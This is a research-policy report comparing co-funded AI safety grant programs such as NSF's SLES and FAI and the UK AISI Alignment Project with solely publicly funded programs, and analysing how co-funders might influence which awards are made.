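# Do Co-funded AI Safety Programs Choose Different Research? Comparing Their Awards With Those of Publicly Funded Programs

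## The programs being compared

Governments fund some of the research on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. They do this partly through grant programs, in which a public body invites proposals on a subject and pays for the ones it selects. In some of these programs, a philanthropy or company adds its own money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that supports basic research across the sciences, has run programs with Amazon and with Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder whose causes include risks from advanced AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has run one whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Government alone funds other AI safety programs. Do the two kinds of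 program fund different topics, institutions and researchers, and if so, is the outside money the reason?

The answer matters to the public as well as to grant applicants. Readers tend to trust publicly funded research partly because they assume a public body chose it on its merits. If a partner pays a quarter of a program's cost and its presence changes how the program spends the other three quarters, the partner has influenced how four times its contribution is spent, and most of that money came from taxpayers. If the partner's money only adds to the budget, the public gets extra research at a discount and has little to object to. AI safety complicates this because some of the companies that contribute also build the kind of system the grantees will study.

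A co-funded program is one that a public body runs and a philanthropy or company (the co-funder) partly pays for. A program is solely publicly funded if one or more government bodies pay for all of it.

### From call to award

Every grant starts with a call, the published document that invites proposals and sets their scope, eligibility and criteria (NSF calls it a "solicitation"). NSF posted *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for the program of the same name (SLES), on February 27, 2023. The agency wanted research on designing systems with machine-learned parts and on producing rigorous evidence that such systems are safe. The two deadlines for proposals were May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. Foundation Projects could receive up to $800,000 over at most three years, and Synergy Projects could receive between $800,001 and $1.5 million over at most four.

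Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He, two professors at the University of Illinois, work on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as payments between accounts. A fraud detector built this way learns from noisy records, and fraudsters then change their habits to evade it. Tong and He led a team that proposed NetSafe, a project to study how to keep such networks safe under both conditions.

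The formal applicant is the university, acting for a principal investigator (PI), the researcher responsible for the project. A SLES project description could run to 15 pages and had to contain separate sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the means of validation. Under NSF's rules, a proposal that lacked any of these sections would be returned without review. NSF did not ask for a letter of intent or a preliminary proposal, so applicants wrote the full proposal before getting any feedback from the agency.

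An NSF program officer, a scientist or engineer on the agency's staff, then picks the reviewers, usually three to ten outside experts. Reviewers judge all NSF proposals on intellectual merit and broader impacts (roughly, benefit to society), and for SLES they also judged the four required sections. The program officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation, and a division director acts on it. A grants officer then reviews the budget and issues the award, and NSF has made no commitment until that point. Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation, the two SLES partners, could observe the review, but NSF ran it and made the decisions.

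In *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks*, Adams (2024) reported on September 18, 2024, eight months after the second deadline, that the team had received $800,000, the most a Foundation Project could get. Adams attributes the money to an "NSF AI-Safety program". That program was SLES, since the agenda that Penn Engineering's ASSET Center published as *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* lists Tong among the SLES grantees, with a talk on NetSafe.

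NSF publishes a short summary of each award, called the award abstract, in its database. A call's award portfolio is the set of all projects funded under it.

AISI handles the middle of the selection process differently. Its co-funded program, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute assessed every application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability, and shortlisted 101, so most applicants were eliminated before writing a full proposal. Shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI on their budget, plan and "theory of change", an account of how the work is supposed to lead to the intended result. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding.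 That was at most 7.5 percent of all applicants and about 59 percent of those shortlisted.

Shortlisted applicants to AISI's Challenge Fund, which is solely publicly funded, get the same kind of help. An AISI "Research Sponsor" works with each of them on the full application, typically for two weeks. Because AISI staff help with proposals whether or not there is a co-funder, this help alone should not make the two portfolios differ.

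### Programs with a co-funder

The oldest of the co-funded programs is the NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon (FAI), which ran from 2019 to 2022. NSF asked for computational research on fairness, with topics such as transparency, explainability, accountability, social bias and broad accessibility, and expected it to draw on psychology, sociology and economics as well as computer science. Amazon paid part of the cost but had no role in selecting proposals. NSF's archived program page does not give Amazon's share. FAI counts as an AI safety program if "safety" covers harm from AI systems in use, but not if it means only preventing catastrophic loss of control. This report includes FAI mainly because it pairs NSF with a company, while SLES pairs NSF with philanthropies.

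SLES came next. NSF planned to spend $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024, on about nine awards a year. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5 million to NSF, which was to "regrant" the money to research projects. If that was the whole private contribution, it came to a quarter of the planned total. It was a big grant by the standards of the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put everything Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024 at around $12 million. (Transformer, a news outlet, discloses that Open Philanthropy is its main funder.)

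In the first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more of both than it had planned. The projects ranged from stress tests for self-driving software at the University of Virginia to mathematical guarantees for generative AI at Harvard. Six of the 11 involved more than one institution.

The planned figure for the second round was again $10 million, but the first round had shown that planned figures are not a reliable guide to actual totals. Some of the individual awards are public. The University of New Hampshire, in *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, lists $1,499,417, just under the Synergy ceiling, for a project that began on August 30, 2024. Georgia Tech, in *AE Professor's Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, reported $400,000 for Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who works on control theory.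 This is probably one university's share of a larger award, because CPS-VO, a website for researchers in the field, labels its entry *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* "Collaborative Research", and Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell gave a talk under the same title at the grantees' meeting. Together with NetSafe, these awards come to about $2.7 million, but the round's actual total is still unresolved.

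Counting the talks on the agenda of that meeting, held in February 2025, is not a reliable way to count the awards either. The agenda lists 21 short talks by SLES grantees from both rounds, but the speakers from Nebraska and Augusta come from institutions that shared one first-round project, and no talk has the title of Princeton's first-round project.

NSF's Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies program, ReDDDoT, is the third American case and fits the comparison least well. NSF launched it with philanthropies including Siegel Family Endowment, the Ford Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and announced more than $18 million for 44 teams in the first round. The award numbers from that round all begin with 24, for 2024. The program covers the ethical and social side of new technology in general. Many of the projects concern AI, such as privacy protection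 for people whose data goes into training sets, but others deal with phosphorus pollution or human waste management and have to be excluded from a comparison of AI safety portfolios.

The figure of 44 may overstate the number of projects, because NSF's list has one entry per institution. A project shared by four institutions appears four times. As an illustration, counting by title gives 37 projects: 20 planning grants, nine workshops and eight large "Phase 2" projects. NSF capped planning grants at $300,000, workshops at $75,000 and Phase 2 projects at $1.5 million. If all 37 projects received their maximum, the total would be $18.7 million, close to what NSF announced, whereas 44 separate projects at the maximum would total about $28 million. Awards can be smaller than the caps, so this doesn't prove the lower count, but it is a reason not to treat "awards" and "projects" as the same thing.

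The British program has by far the largest coalition of backers. AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, about $20 million at the time, which was roughly the planned size of SLES. Alignment research is the study of how to build AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. The original backers included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies from Britain and Canada. A second group, including OpenAI and Microsoft, joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The 60 grantees in the first round came from eight countries.

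It is not entirely clear what the £27 million covers. In the February press release, the government described the money as "available" and promised a second round for the summer, which suggests that some of it might have been for later grants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that the first round alone had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. Individual grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million.

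After the February awards, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still expected to reopen applications for a second round in summer 2026, as it wrote in *Our priority research areas*. By mid-August, AISI had updated the project's website to say that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programs. Unless that changes, the Alignment Project's portfolio is one round of about 60 projects.

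### Programs paid for by government alone

AISI's own solely public programs are smaller and more recent than NSF's, but they have a great advantage for the comparison because AISI also runs co-funded programs. The first was the Systemic Safety Grants, announced at the Seoul AI summit and meant to make society more resilient as AI spreads into hospitals, financial markets, energy grids and the like. AISI selected 20 projects (UK AI Security Institute, *Grants*). *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) gives a ceiling of £200,000 per grant and a total of about £4 million. Twenty grants at the ceiling would come to exactly £4 million, so the reported total may be a budget rather than the sum of actual awards. The article is from March 2026, but the grants are older, since AISI described the projects as under way on a page that also advertised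 a webinar for June 2025.

The webinar was for the Challenge Fund, which AISI opened on March 5, 2025. The fund offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to researchers at universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad, for work on subjects including cyberattacks, misuse of AI and ways around a model's safeguards. AISI's grants page lists the size of each grant but not the total budget or the number of awards.

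The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public body, announced Safeguarded AI in 2024. Transformer put the program's budget at £59 million, more than twice what the Alignment Project reached with all its partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the research teams as experts in category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics), formal verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and "sociotechnical integration". ARIA is also one of the public members of the Alignment Project's coalition.

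Dividing a program's total funding by its number of grants, where both are available, gives a rough idea of grant size. The averages below only illustrate the method, and each relies on a figure with a known weakness.

| Program | Kind | Total | Projects | Average | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, first round | Co-funded | $10.9 million | 11 | $990,000 | Omits the second round |
| ReDDDoT, first round | Co-funded | over $18 million | 37 | $490,000 | Mixes workshops with large projects |
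| Alignment Project | Co-funded | £27 million | 60 | £450,000 | Some money may not have gone to these 60 |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Solely public | about £4 million | 20 | £200,000 | Total may be a budget |

AISI's Alignment Project offered grants of up to £1 million, five times the maximum in either of the institute's solely public programs. A grant of that size can pay for a team, which £200,000 often cannot, so some of the difference between the portfolios could come from grant size rather than from a co-funder's preferences. All three American programs have a co-funder, so the publicly funded call to compare them with has to come from elsewhere in NSF's catalog.

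### Hard cases for the definition

A research institute funded by two government agencies, such as NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts as solely publicly funded because both agencies spend public money. The funding-opportunities website Granted has a copy of an NSF call for AI institutes whose partners include NIST and an office of the Department of Defense, but also the Simons Foundation, Capital One and Intel. Those three private partners make the program co-funded. A particular institute under it might still run on agency money alone, so anyone who compares single institutes instead of whole programs would need to find out who paid for each one.

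Under the same rule, money from foreign governments counts as public. Australia's and Canada's AI Safety Institutes both back the Alignment Project, and their support alone would not make the program co-funded, but OpenAI's £5.6 million does.

A fund that companies pay for entirely fits neither category, because no public body runs it. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, the AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, one of its own products, to researchers who study the safety of models that anyone can download. Such programs may well support the same people as SLES or the Alignment Project, but they can't show what happens to a public program when someone else helps pay for it.

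Computing time is the hardest contribution to classify. When the Alignment Project started, AWS and Anthropic were to supply dedicated computing resources for the grantees. It seems right to count a partner that gives only computing as a co-funder, because experiments on large models need a lot of it, and the program would otherwise have to buy it or fund cheaper research. But computing should be listed separately from cash, especially when nobody has published its value. Cloud credits can't pay a student's salary, and they are worth a great deal to a researcher who trains models but almost nothing to one who proves theorems. The Alignment Project counts as co-funded either way, because OpenAI pledged funding, but the classification of computing would matter for a program whose only private partner was a cloud company. If a public body supplies the computing itself, as AISI says it may do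 in the Challenge Fund, the program stays solely public.

The Alignment Project also offers applicants venture capital from private investors. These investors receive a stake in a company, so their investments are not grants and are not part of the award portfolio, even when the investor is a coalition member.

### What there is to work from

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report by SLES grantees on the February 2025 meeting that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, traces most of the program's grantees to control theory, formal methods or the study of cyber-physical systems (machines such as cars and drones in which software controls something physical). For that reason, the organizers also invited people from machine learning theory and natural language processing. This description comes from people who know the grantees, but it covers only one program and doesn't compare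 it with a solely public one. NSF might fund much the same researchers in programs it pays for alone. Finding out requires comparing the funders' award lists, project by project, for both kinds of program.

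## What co-funder influence means and how it could work

Co-funder influence is the difference between the awards a public body made and those it would have made without the co-funder. Award lists can show that a co-funded program paid for more research on some topic than a solely publicly funded one did. They can't show whether the co-funder caused that, because they don't include what the public body would have funded without the co-funder.

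To put a number on this, pick some measurable feature of an award portfolio, such as the share of projects about language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Let W be that share in the portfolio the agency funded with the partner, and let A be the share it would have funded alone. Then:

influence = W − A

Anyone can work out W from a published list, but A can't be observed because an agency can't run the same competition twice. Every estimate of influence therefore uses a substitute for A. The result also depends on which feature of the awards is measured. A partner might shift a program toward its favorite topic without changing which universities win, so its influence would be large when measured by topic and zero when measured by university.

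"Without the co-funder" leaves open how much money the agency has. A partner brings cash, and a bigger program differs from a smaller one even if nobody's preferences come into it. To keep size apart from preference, let A be the share the agency would have chosen alone with the same total budget, and let S be the share it would have chosen alone with only its own, smaller budget. The whole change that follows the partner's arrival is then:

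W − S = (W − A) + (A − S)

W − A is the co-funder's influence, and A − S is the effect of added volume, meaning extra money spent on more of the agency's own choices.

In an invented example, an agency has £10 million, each project costs £1 million, and reviewers have ranked every proposal. Four of the top ten proposals are about language models and the rest are about robots, so S is 40 percent. A company then adds £5 million. Three of the next five proposals are about language models, so if the agency chose alone with £15 million, seven of its 15 projects would be about language models, and A is about 47 percent. With the company involved, ten of the 15 funded projects are about language models, so W is about 67 percent. The share has risen by about 27 percentage points, of which 20 come from the company's influence and about seven from the larger budget.

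### Agreement, added volume and displacement

Suppose the same agency had drafted a call that prioritized language models before it spoke to the company. The company liked the draft and joined, and ten of the 15 awards went to language models, its favorite subject. The agency would have funded the same ten if the company had withdrawn the day before publication and the treasury had replaced its £5 million. The company therefore agreed with the agency's priorities but had no influence on the awards, although a critic comparing them with the company's mission statement would suspect that it did. Partners choose which public programs to join, so there is probably some agreement of this kind in every co-funded program.

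The Alignment Project has a likely example. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that AI labs are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outside teams should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. The project's grantees include many theorists, from mathematicians to economists. But AISI had invited proposals from disciplines as far apart as computer science and cognitive science in July 2025, about half a year before OpenAI joined. OpenAI could have picked the program because it already funded the research OpenAI wanted from outsiders.

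To illustrate added volume, suppose the agency finalizes its ranking of all proposals before it learns whether the company will contribute. If the company does, the agency funds the top 15; otherwise, it funds the top ten. The company can't affect the ranking, but the mix of topics can still change, as it did from 40 to 47 percent above, because the proposals just below the cutoff may differ from those just above it. If reviewers tend to mark down unfamiliar ideas, for example, a bigger budget will reach more of them. Someone who compared a large co-funded program with a small public one could easily mistake this effect of budget size for a co-funder's preferences.

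Displacement is harder to spot. This time the agency had planned to spend £15 million on AI. It accepts the company's £5 million, cuts its own contribution to £10 million and spends the £5 million it saves on quantum sensors. The same 15 AI projects win, so the company has not influenced the AI portfolio. Studying the AI awards would not reveal any effect, even though the company's money has, in effect, paid for quantum sensors.

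A partner's offer can also have the opposite effect and persuade an agency to put its own money into a program it would not otherwise have started. A would then have no value, because without the partner there would be no portfolio to measure. This is a real possibility for SLES. If NSF would not have opened a program on this subject by itself, the partners' biggest effect was to bring the agency's own share, about $15 million, into safety research. Comparing topics within SLES would not reveal that effect.

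### The wording of the call

A co-funder can affect the awards before anyone applies, by helping to decide the call's topic. NSF described SLES as building on the "joint goals" of the agency and its two partners. It ruled out research on defending systems against adversaries and projects that would improve safety only as a side effect of better accuracy. It wanted researchers to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", and it suggested that some projects might need to reverse-engineer the internal logic of a trained model. Both are standard concerns of alignment research, which Open Philanthropy also funds directly.

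These passages may reflect the partners' influence, but NSF's own program directors could also have written them, since many computer scientists had the same concerns by 2023. The published call doesn't record who drafted what. Similarly, the ban on adversarial research may reflect a partner's priorities, or it may simply have been a way to keep SLES from overlapping with NSF's cybersecurity program.

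Amazon's interests are also visible in the first FAI call, from 2019. NSF called fair and unbiased AI an important part of Amazon's own AI initiatives, and its examples of application areas included speech, computer vision and logistics. Amazon sells a voice assistant and runs one of the world's largest delivery networks. NSF encouraged proposals from all application areas, but the examples suggest that Amazon might have helped choose the subject, even though it had no part in choosing the proposals. Keeping a partner off the review panel does not prevent this kind of influence.

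The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, provides some evidence on how far an outside party can steer a call. Some of its calls are targeted, meaning that they set money aside for a particular subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) mainly examines how scientists respond to these calls, but its online appendix also describes where they come from. Congress regularly asks for research on particular diseases when it passes the NIH budget, and an earlier study by Hegde and Sampat found that those diseases are often the subject of grants that NIH awards through targeted calls.

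NIH staff can weaken these requests, though. After the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, Congress asked for work on Zika, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against a range of pathogens. Myers concludes that the agency's own priorities mix with those of Congress and weaken their effect. If program staff can do that to the body that sets their budget, they can presumably do it to a partner who pays for a quarter of one program. Unlike Congress, however, a partner can easily take its money elsewhere before the call comes out.

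Research on industry sponsorship is less reassuring. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney carried out a scoping review, which maps the published findings on a question without pooling them into one estimate. They found 36 articles on whether corporate sponsors affect research agendas, seven of which analyzed internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), the companies promoted research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits. They spread those agendas through conferences, committees and joint initiatives with people outside the industry.

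A joint grant program would fit that description well. But these seven studies are not a fair sample of corporate behavior. *The 'snowball effect'*, an interview study of researchers who had taken alcohol industry money early in their careers, recounts how American lawsuits in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release over 70 million pages. Scholars learned what those companies wanted from research because the companies' misconduct had led to lawsuits. No comparable archive exists for AI companies or philanthropies, so the studies show that this route can work, but not how often anyone uses it.

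### Who decides to apply

Reviewers can only choose among the proposals they get, and a co-funder's terms can affect who applies. In FAI, NSF required winners to release their code under a permissive open-source license and to give both NSF and Amazon a royalty-free license to any invention they patented. These terms might have deterred a professor who hoped to found a company, while another might have applied because Amazon could offer internships to students. NSF set no limit on who could lead an FAI project, but for SLES it barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals in any way, including by writing letters of support.

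The Alignment Project's coalition widened the range of applicants more directly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told companies that they could apply because some funders in the coalition accepted for-profit applicants. The Challenge Fund, which is solely public, is for universities and nonprofits. AISI also encouraged unsuccessful applicants for Challenge Fund and Systemic Safety grants to try the Alignment Project, so some of the 60 co-funded projects may be ideas that a solely public program had turned down. That would make the portfolios differ because of the order in which AISI opened its programs, not because of any partner's influence.

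How much does money on its own attract researchers to a subject? This was Myers's main question. For each scientist and each NIH call, Myers compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier publications, using a formula developed for finding related medical papers:

similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b)

The sum runs over all topics j. The weight w(j, a) is large if topic j is common in document a but rare in the literature as a whole, so two texts score highly when they share unusual topics. Myers then modeled each scientist's decision to apply as a trade-off between the value of a grant, given the money available and the likely competition, and the cost of moving to the new subject.

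Persuading a scientist to move by one standard deviation of similarity took a fourfold increase in expected funding. The appendix shows how small that move is. A team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys could next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, and those two options are roughly one standard deviation apart. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, puts the price at an extra $1 million a year.

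Researchers' fit with a funding call affected whether they applied far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a call had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

By this standard, the SLES partners' money gave researchers very little incentive to change fields. If Open Philanthropy's $5 million was the whole private contribution, it raised the planned budget by a third, which is unlikely to have turned many database researchers into safety researchers. A partner would have a much better chance of changing the applicant pool by helping to word the call, because the people who apply are those whose work is already close to the subject it describes. So if SLES money went largely to control theorists and formal methods experts, as the grantees'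 own report suggests, the program's description probably mattered more than its budget.

But the NIH estimate may overstate what it costs to get AI researchers to change subjects. A single piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs over $100,000, while a computer science theorist can change subjects with little more than a few months of reading. Myers also notes that NIH staff use targeted calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the calls cover subjects that scientists had tended to avoid. Researchers don't seem to avoid AI alignment, since the Alignment Project received 800 applications.

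A bigger gap in the evidence is that the estimates come from NIH calls, which have no company sponsor. They show how money and topic attract researchers, but not how a particular partner attracts or deters them. *The 'snowball effect'* notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry funding, even for industries as well studied as tobacco. A researcher who distrusts OpenAI might skip a program that it pays for, but nobody has measured how many do.

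### Scoring and selection

Partners' formal role in choosing awards varies a lot between programs. The table orders the programs from no private involvement to the most.

| Program | Can a co-funder see proposals? | Can it score them? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | No co-funder | No co-funder | Public bodies, with an expert panel |
| FAI | No | No | NSF |
| SLES | Yes, along with anonymized reviews | No | NSF |
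| Alignment Project | Yes | Yes, by its own criteria | A selection board |

People from companies can have a role even in the solely publicly funded programs in the top row. UK AISI had two public funding bodies run the selection for the Systemic Safety Grants. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The panel's chair, Siân John, is the chief technology officer of NCC Group, a cybersecurity company. This isn't improper, since agencies need experts and many experts work in industry. But "solely publicly funded" describes only who pays for a program, and people with a commercial interest may still help choose its awards.

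In FAI, NSF did not let Amazon take part in the review or observe it. NSF gave Amazon only totals, such as the number of proposals and how many fell into each rating category. Amazon learned the winners' names and budgets when it had to pay them.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could see much more in SLES. NSF let them observe the review and gave them access to the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed, but they had no vote. They could still have influenced the awards if program officers hoped for another contribution and avoided projects that the partners would find hard to defend. The officers may just as well have ignored the observers, and NSF has published nothing that would show which happened. The access was useful to the partners in another way, because a philanthropy that has read the rejected proposals can fund some of them itself.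 Those grants would affect the field without appearing in the SLES portfolio.

The Alignment Project gives its partners the most room to influence awards. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* told applicants in July 2025 that a panel would assess full applications against set criteria, and that each funder in the coalition might also "review and score" them against its own criteria. AISI listed its own five criteria but none of the funders'. In its answers to applicants' questions, AISI said that "certain funders", rather than each funder, might apply additional scoring methods, and that a Selection Board Panel would make the funding decisions.

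OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its money increases the number of "already-vetted, high-quality projects" that can get funding in the current round, and that it does not create a new selection process or "influence the existing process". By this account, the money only increases how many projects are funded, like the sealed envelope in the thought experiment.

The timing mostly supports OpenAI. Full applications were due on October 15, 2025, and OpenAI's contribution became public in February 2026, so the call and the applicants were settled months earlier. Its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects at the average grant of £450,000. If those were the next 12 on a list that AISI had already ranked, OpenAI had no influence on the topics.

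However, there is no public record of what happened between October and February. AISI announced the new partners and the winners on the same day, and under the guidance a funder could have scored the applications before then. The two documents are consistent, because OpenAI may have had the option and never used it. But OpenAI is the only source for the claim, which covers only its own role. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had belonged to the coalition since the launch, before selection began. AISI could clear up most of this by publishing the date of its final ranking and the names of any funders that did their own scoring.

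Studies of industry sponsorship show what can happen when a sponsor has complete control over selection. Nineteen of the 36 articles in the Fabbri review compared research topics by sponsor and found that industry tends to favor research on things it can sell. Medical companies fund studies of drugs and devices, and food companies fund studies of single nutrients, which they can advertise on packages. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites another study by Fabbri's group, which examined projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 percent of those projects dealt with physical activity and only 10 percent with highly processed food, a balance that suits companies that sell such food.

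These numbers are limited because only two of the food companies, Coca-Cola and the Mars Center for Cocoa Health Science, had disclosed enough detail to analyze, according to the University of Sydney. Comparing topics by sponsor also yields something like W without A, because Coca-Cola may have sought out scientists who already studied exercise and would have continued with other funding.

There is little newer evidence. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, one of Fabbri's coauthors, spoke about research agendas, and the evidence she cited was again a scoping review by her own group.

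Coca-Cola chose its own grantees, while every co-funded program in the table has a public body between the partner and the researcher, so the food industry's 40 percent is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast for AI safety. The comparison is also closer for some partners than for others. Open Philanthropy has no product to protect, though it has views about which risks matter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon sell AI, and for them the equivalent of exercise research might be work on how users misuse it, which would draw attention away from what the developers choose to build. This is a guess, but topic data could test it.

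### Which partner pays for which award

Partners can pool their money, split the cost of each project, or fund different projects. The SLES partners pooled their money, and NSF asked grantees to acknowledge "funds provided to the National Science Foundation" by the two partners, so no SLES award belongs to a particular partner. In FAI, every winning project was funded through both an NSF grant and a separate agreement with Amazon. Applicants submitted a single budget and learned how NSF and Amazon would divide it only after winning.

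At least one partner in the Alignment Project paid for its own set of awards. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute would contribute up to $1 million "specifically" for Canadian research. The institute contributed the money through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists the four resulting projects, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta. One uses game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI agents work together, and another uses statistics to estimate failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Three of the four researchers already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

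Each of the four projects gets $165,000 for a year and might get a second year. Funding all four costs $660,000 for one year and would cost $1.32 million for two, so CIFAR can't extend them all at the same rate without going over its $1 million.

Canada's case shows how easily a partner in this coalition can reserve its contribution for a particular kind of project. Canada is a public partner, not a co-funder, but a company could reserve its contribution for a particular topic in the same way.

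The reservation may not have changed who won. If AISI's own ranking already had four Canadian projects above the cutoff, Canada's money paid for projects that would have won anyway, and AISI could spend what it saved on other projects anywhere in the world. If the ranking had only two above the cutoff, the reservation brought in two that would otherwise have lost. When a partner reserves an amount E for a category on which the agency would have spent N anyway, the extra spending on that category can be as low as E − N, or zero if N is larger. A list of who paid for each award would be very useful, but it would not settle the question of influence, because the agency may have moved its own money in response to the partner's.

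Paying for a whole project can also affect how researchers carry it out. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials. In most of the industry-funded trials, the control group received a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug, so the sponsors largely avoided testing their products against a competitor's. A co-funder would find it harder to influence study design this way in FAI, where NSF's reviewers had approved each project's design before Amazon knew which projects it was funding. It would be easier in a program where one partner pays the full cost of an award and scores the application itself.

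### Contact after the award

Amazon had the smallest role in choosing projects but the largest after they began. NSF let it require reports in its own format, along with phone calls, meetings and on-site reviews. Researchers also had to budget for two meetings a year, one in the Washington, D.C., area and one in Seattle, where Amazon has its headquarters. Amazon scientists could advise a project if the grantee agreed.

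NSF did set limits. The advisers were not to "control or direct the research", grantees could ignore them, and NSF did not pass on its own project reports. The SLES partners did receive the annual and final reports that grantees sent to NSF, but there was no provision for them to demand their own reports or visits.

In the Alignment Project, grantees deal mostly with UK AISI. It told applicants to expect monthly calls with their Research Sponsor, and it pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. Whether a grantee needs permission to publish depends on the project and the source of the money. A permission requirement could matter a great deal to an academic, and applicants could not know in advance which funder they would have.

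None of this can change an award already made, so by the definition above it is not influence on that round. It could affect later rounds if a grantee who has spent three years talking to Amazon's engineers writes the next proposal with their problems in mind. It could also discourage people from applying. And it might change the research itself in ways that a list of awards would not show.

The remaining ten articles in the Fabbri review used surveys and interviews with researchers about this kind of experience. The University of Sydney reports that industry funding accompanied a shift toward applied research with commercial uses. Opinions on whether industry should help set the agenda were mixed and tended to vary with whether the person accepted industry money.

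*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out that surveys are a weak tool for this purpose because researchers may not notice what has shaped their own choices. Earlier studies also disagree about whether ties between universities and companies skew academic research at all. A worse problem for comparing programs, also raised in the article, is that most studies look only at researchers with a direct link to a company, although a company's priorities can spread to people who have never taken its money.

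Something similar could easily have happened in AI safety, where a few philanthropies and AI companies have paid for much of the early research and helped define its vocabulary. If NSF and AISI staff got their idea of what counts as a safety problem from that research, a program with only public funding may already reflect a co-funder's priorities. Its awards would then look much like those of a co-funded program, and the comparison would show little influence even if co-funders had a great deal.

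## Choosing a comparable publicly funded call

To estimate what a public body would have funded without its partner, a researcher needs a comparator, meaning a similar call funded only with public money. The ideal comparator would be the same agency's call from the same year, identical except that it had no partner. None of the co-funded programs here has one, so the researcher has to look for the call whose differences distort the comparison least. Six features matter most: the public body, the period, the scope, the size of the awards, who may apply and how the agency reviews proposals.

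Agencies differ in their staff, reviewers and purpose. NSF pays for basic research, while AISI wants findings and tools that governments can use, so comparing SLES with an AISI program would mostly measure differences between the two agencies. Another NSF program is a better comparison, especially if it has the same staff. NSF listed four program directors in the SLES call, and all four also appear in calls covering three NSF programs without a private partner: Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS), Formal Methods in the Field (FMitF) and Robust Intelligence (RI).

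The period matters because AI researchers change subjects quickly. The first SLES deadline came six months after the release of ChatGPT, and a portfolio from 2019 would contain few projects on chatbots, regardless of funder. Agencies also change their rules. A later NSF call, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, combined CPS with the agency's core computing programs and set a single limit of $1 million per project. A study of SLES should therefore use CPS awards from before that change.

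A call's scope determines which topics can appear in its portfolio, and its eligibility rules determine which institutions can. The size limit affects whether applicants propose work for one laboratory or several, and the review procedure affects which eligible proposals win.

The table shows each co-funded call above its candidates. The candidate for FAI is another NSF program, Designing Accountable Software Systems (DASS).

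| Call | Applications due | Award size | Who could apply | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES (co-funded) | May 2023 and January 2024 | Up to $1.5 million | US universities and nonprofits | Safety of systems with machine-learned parts |
| FMitF | February 2023 | Up to $750,000 | US universities and nonprofits | Mathematical methods for building correct systems |
| CPS | Any time, or June 2023 for the largest projects | Up to $7 million | US universities and nonprofits | Physical systems that software controls |
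| RI | Any time, or December 2022 for medium projects | Up to $1.2 million | US universities and nonprofits | AI in general |
| FAI (co-funded) | August 2021 | $600,000 to $1 million | US universities and nonprofits | Fairness in AI |
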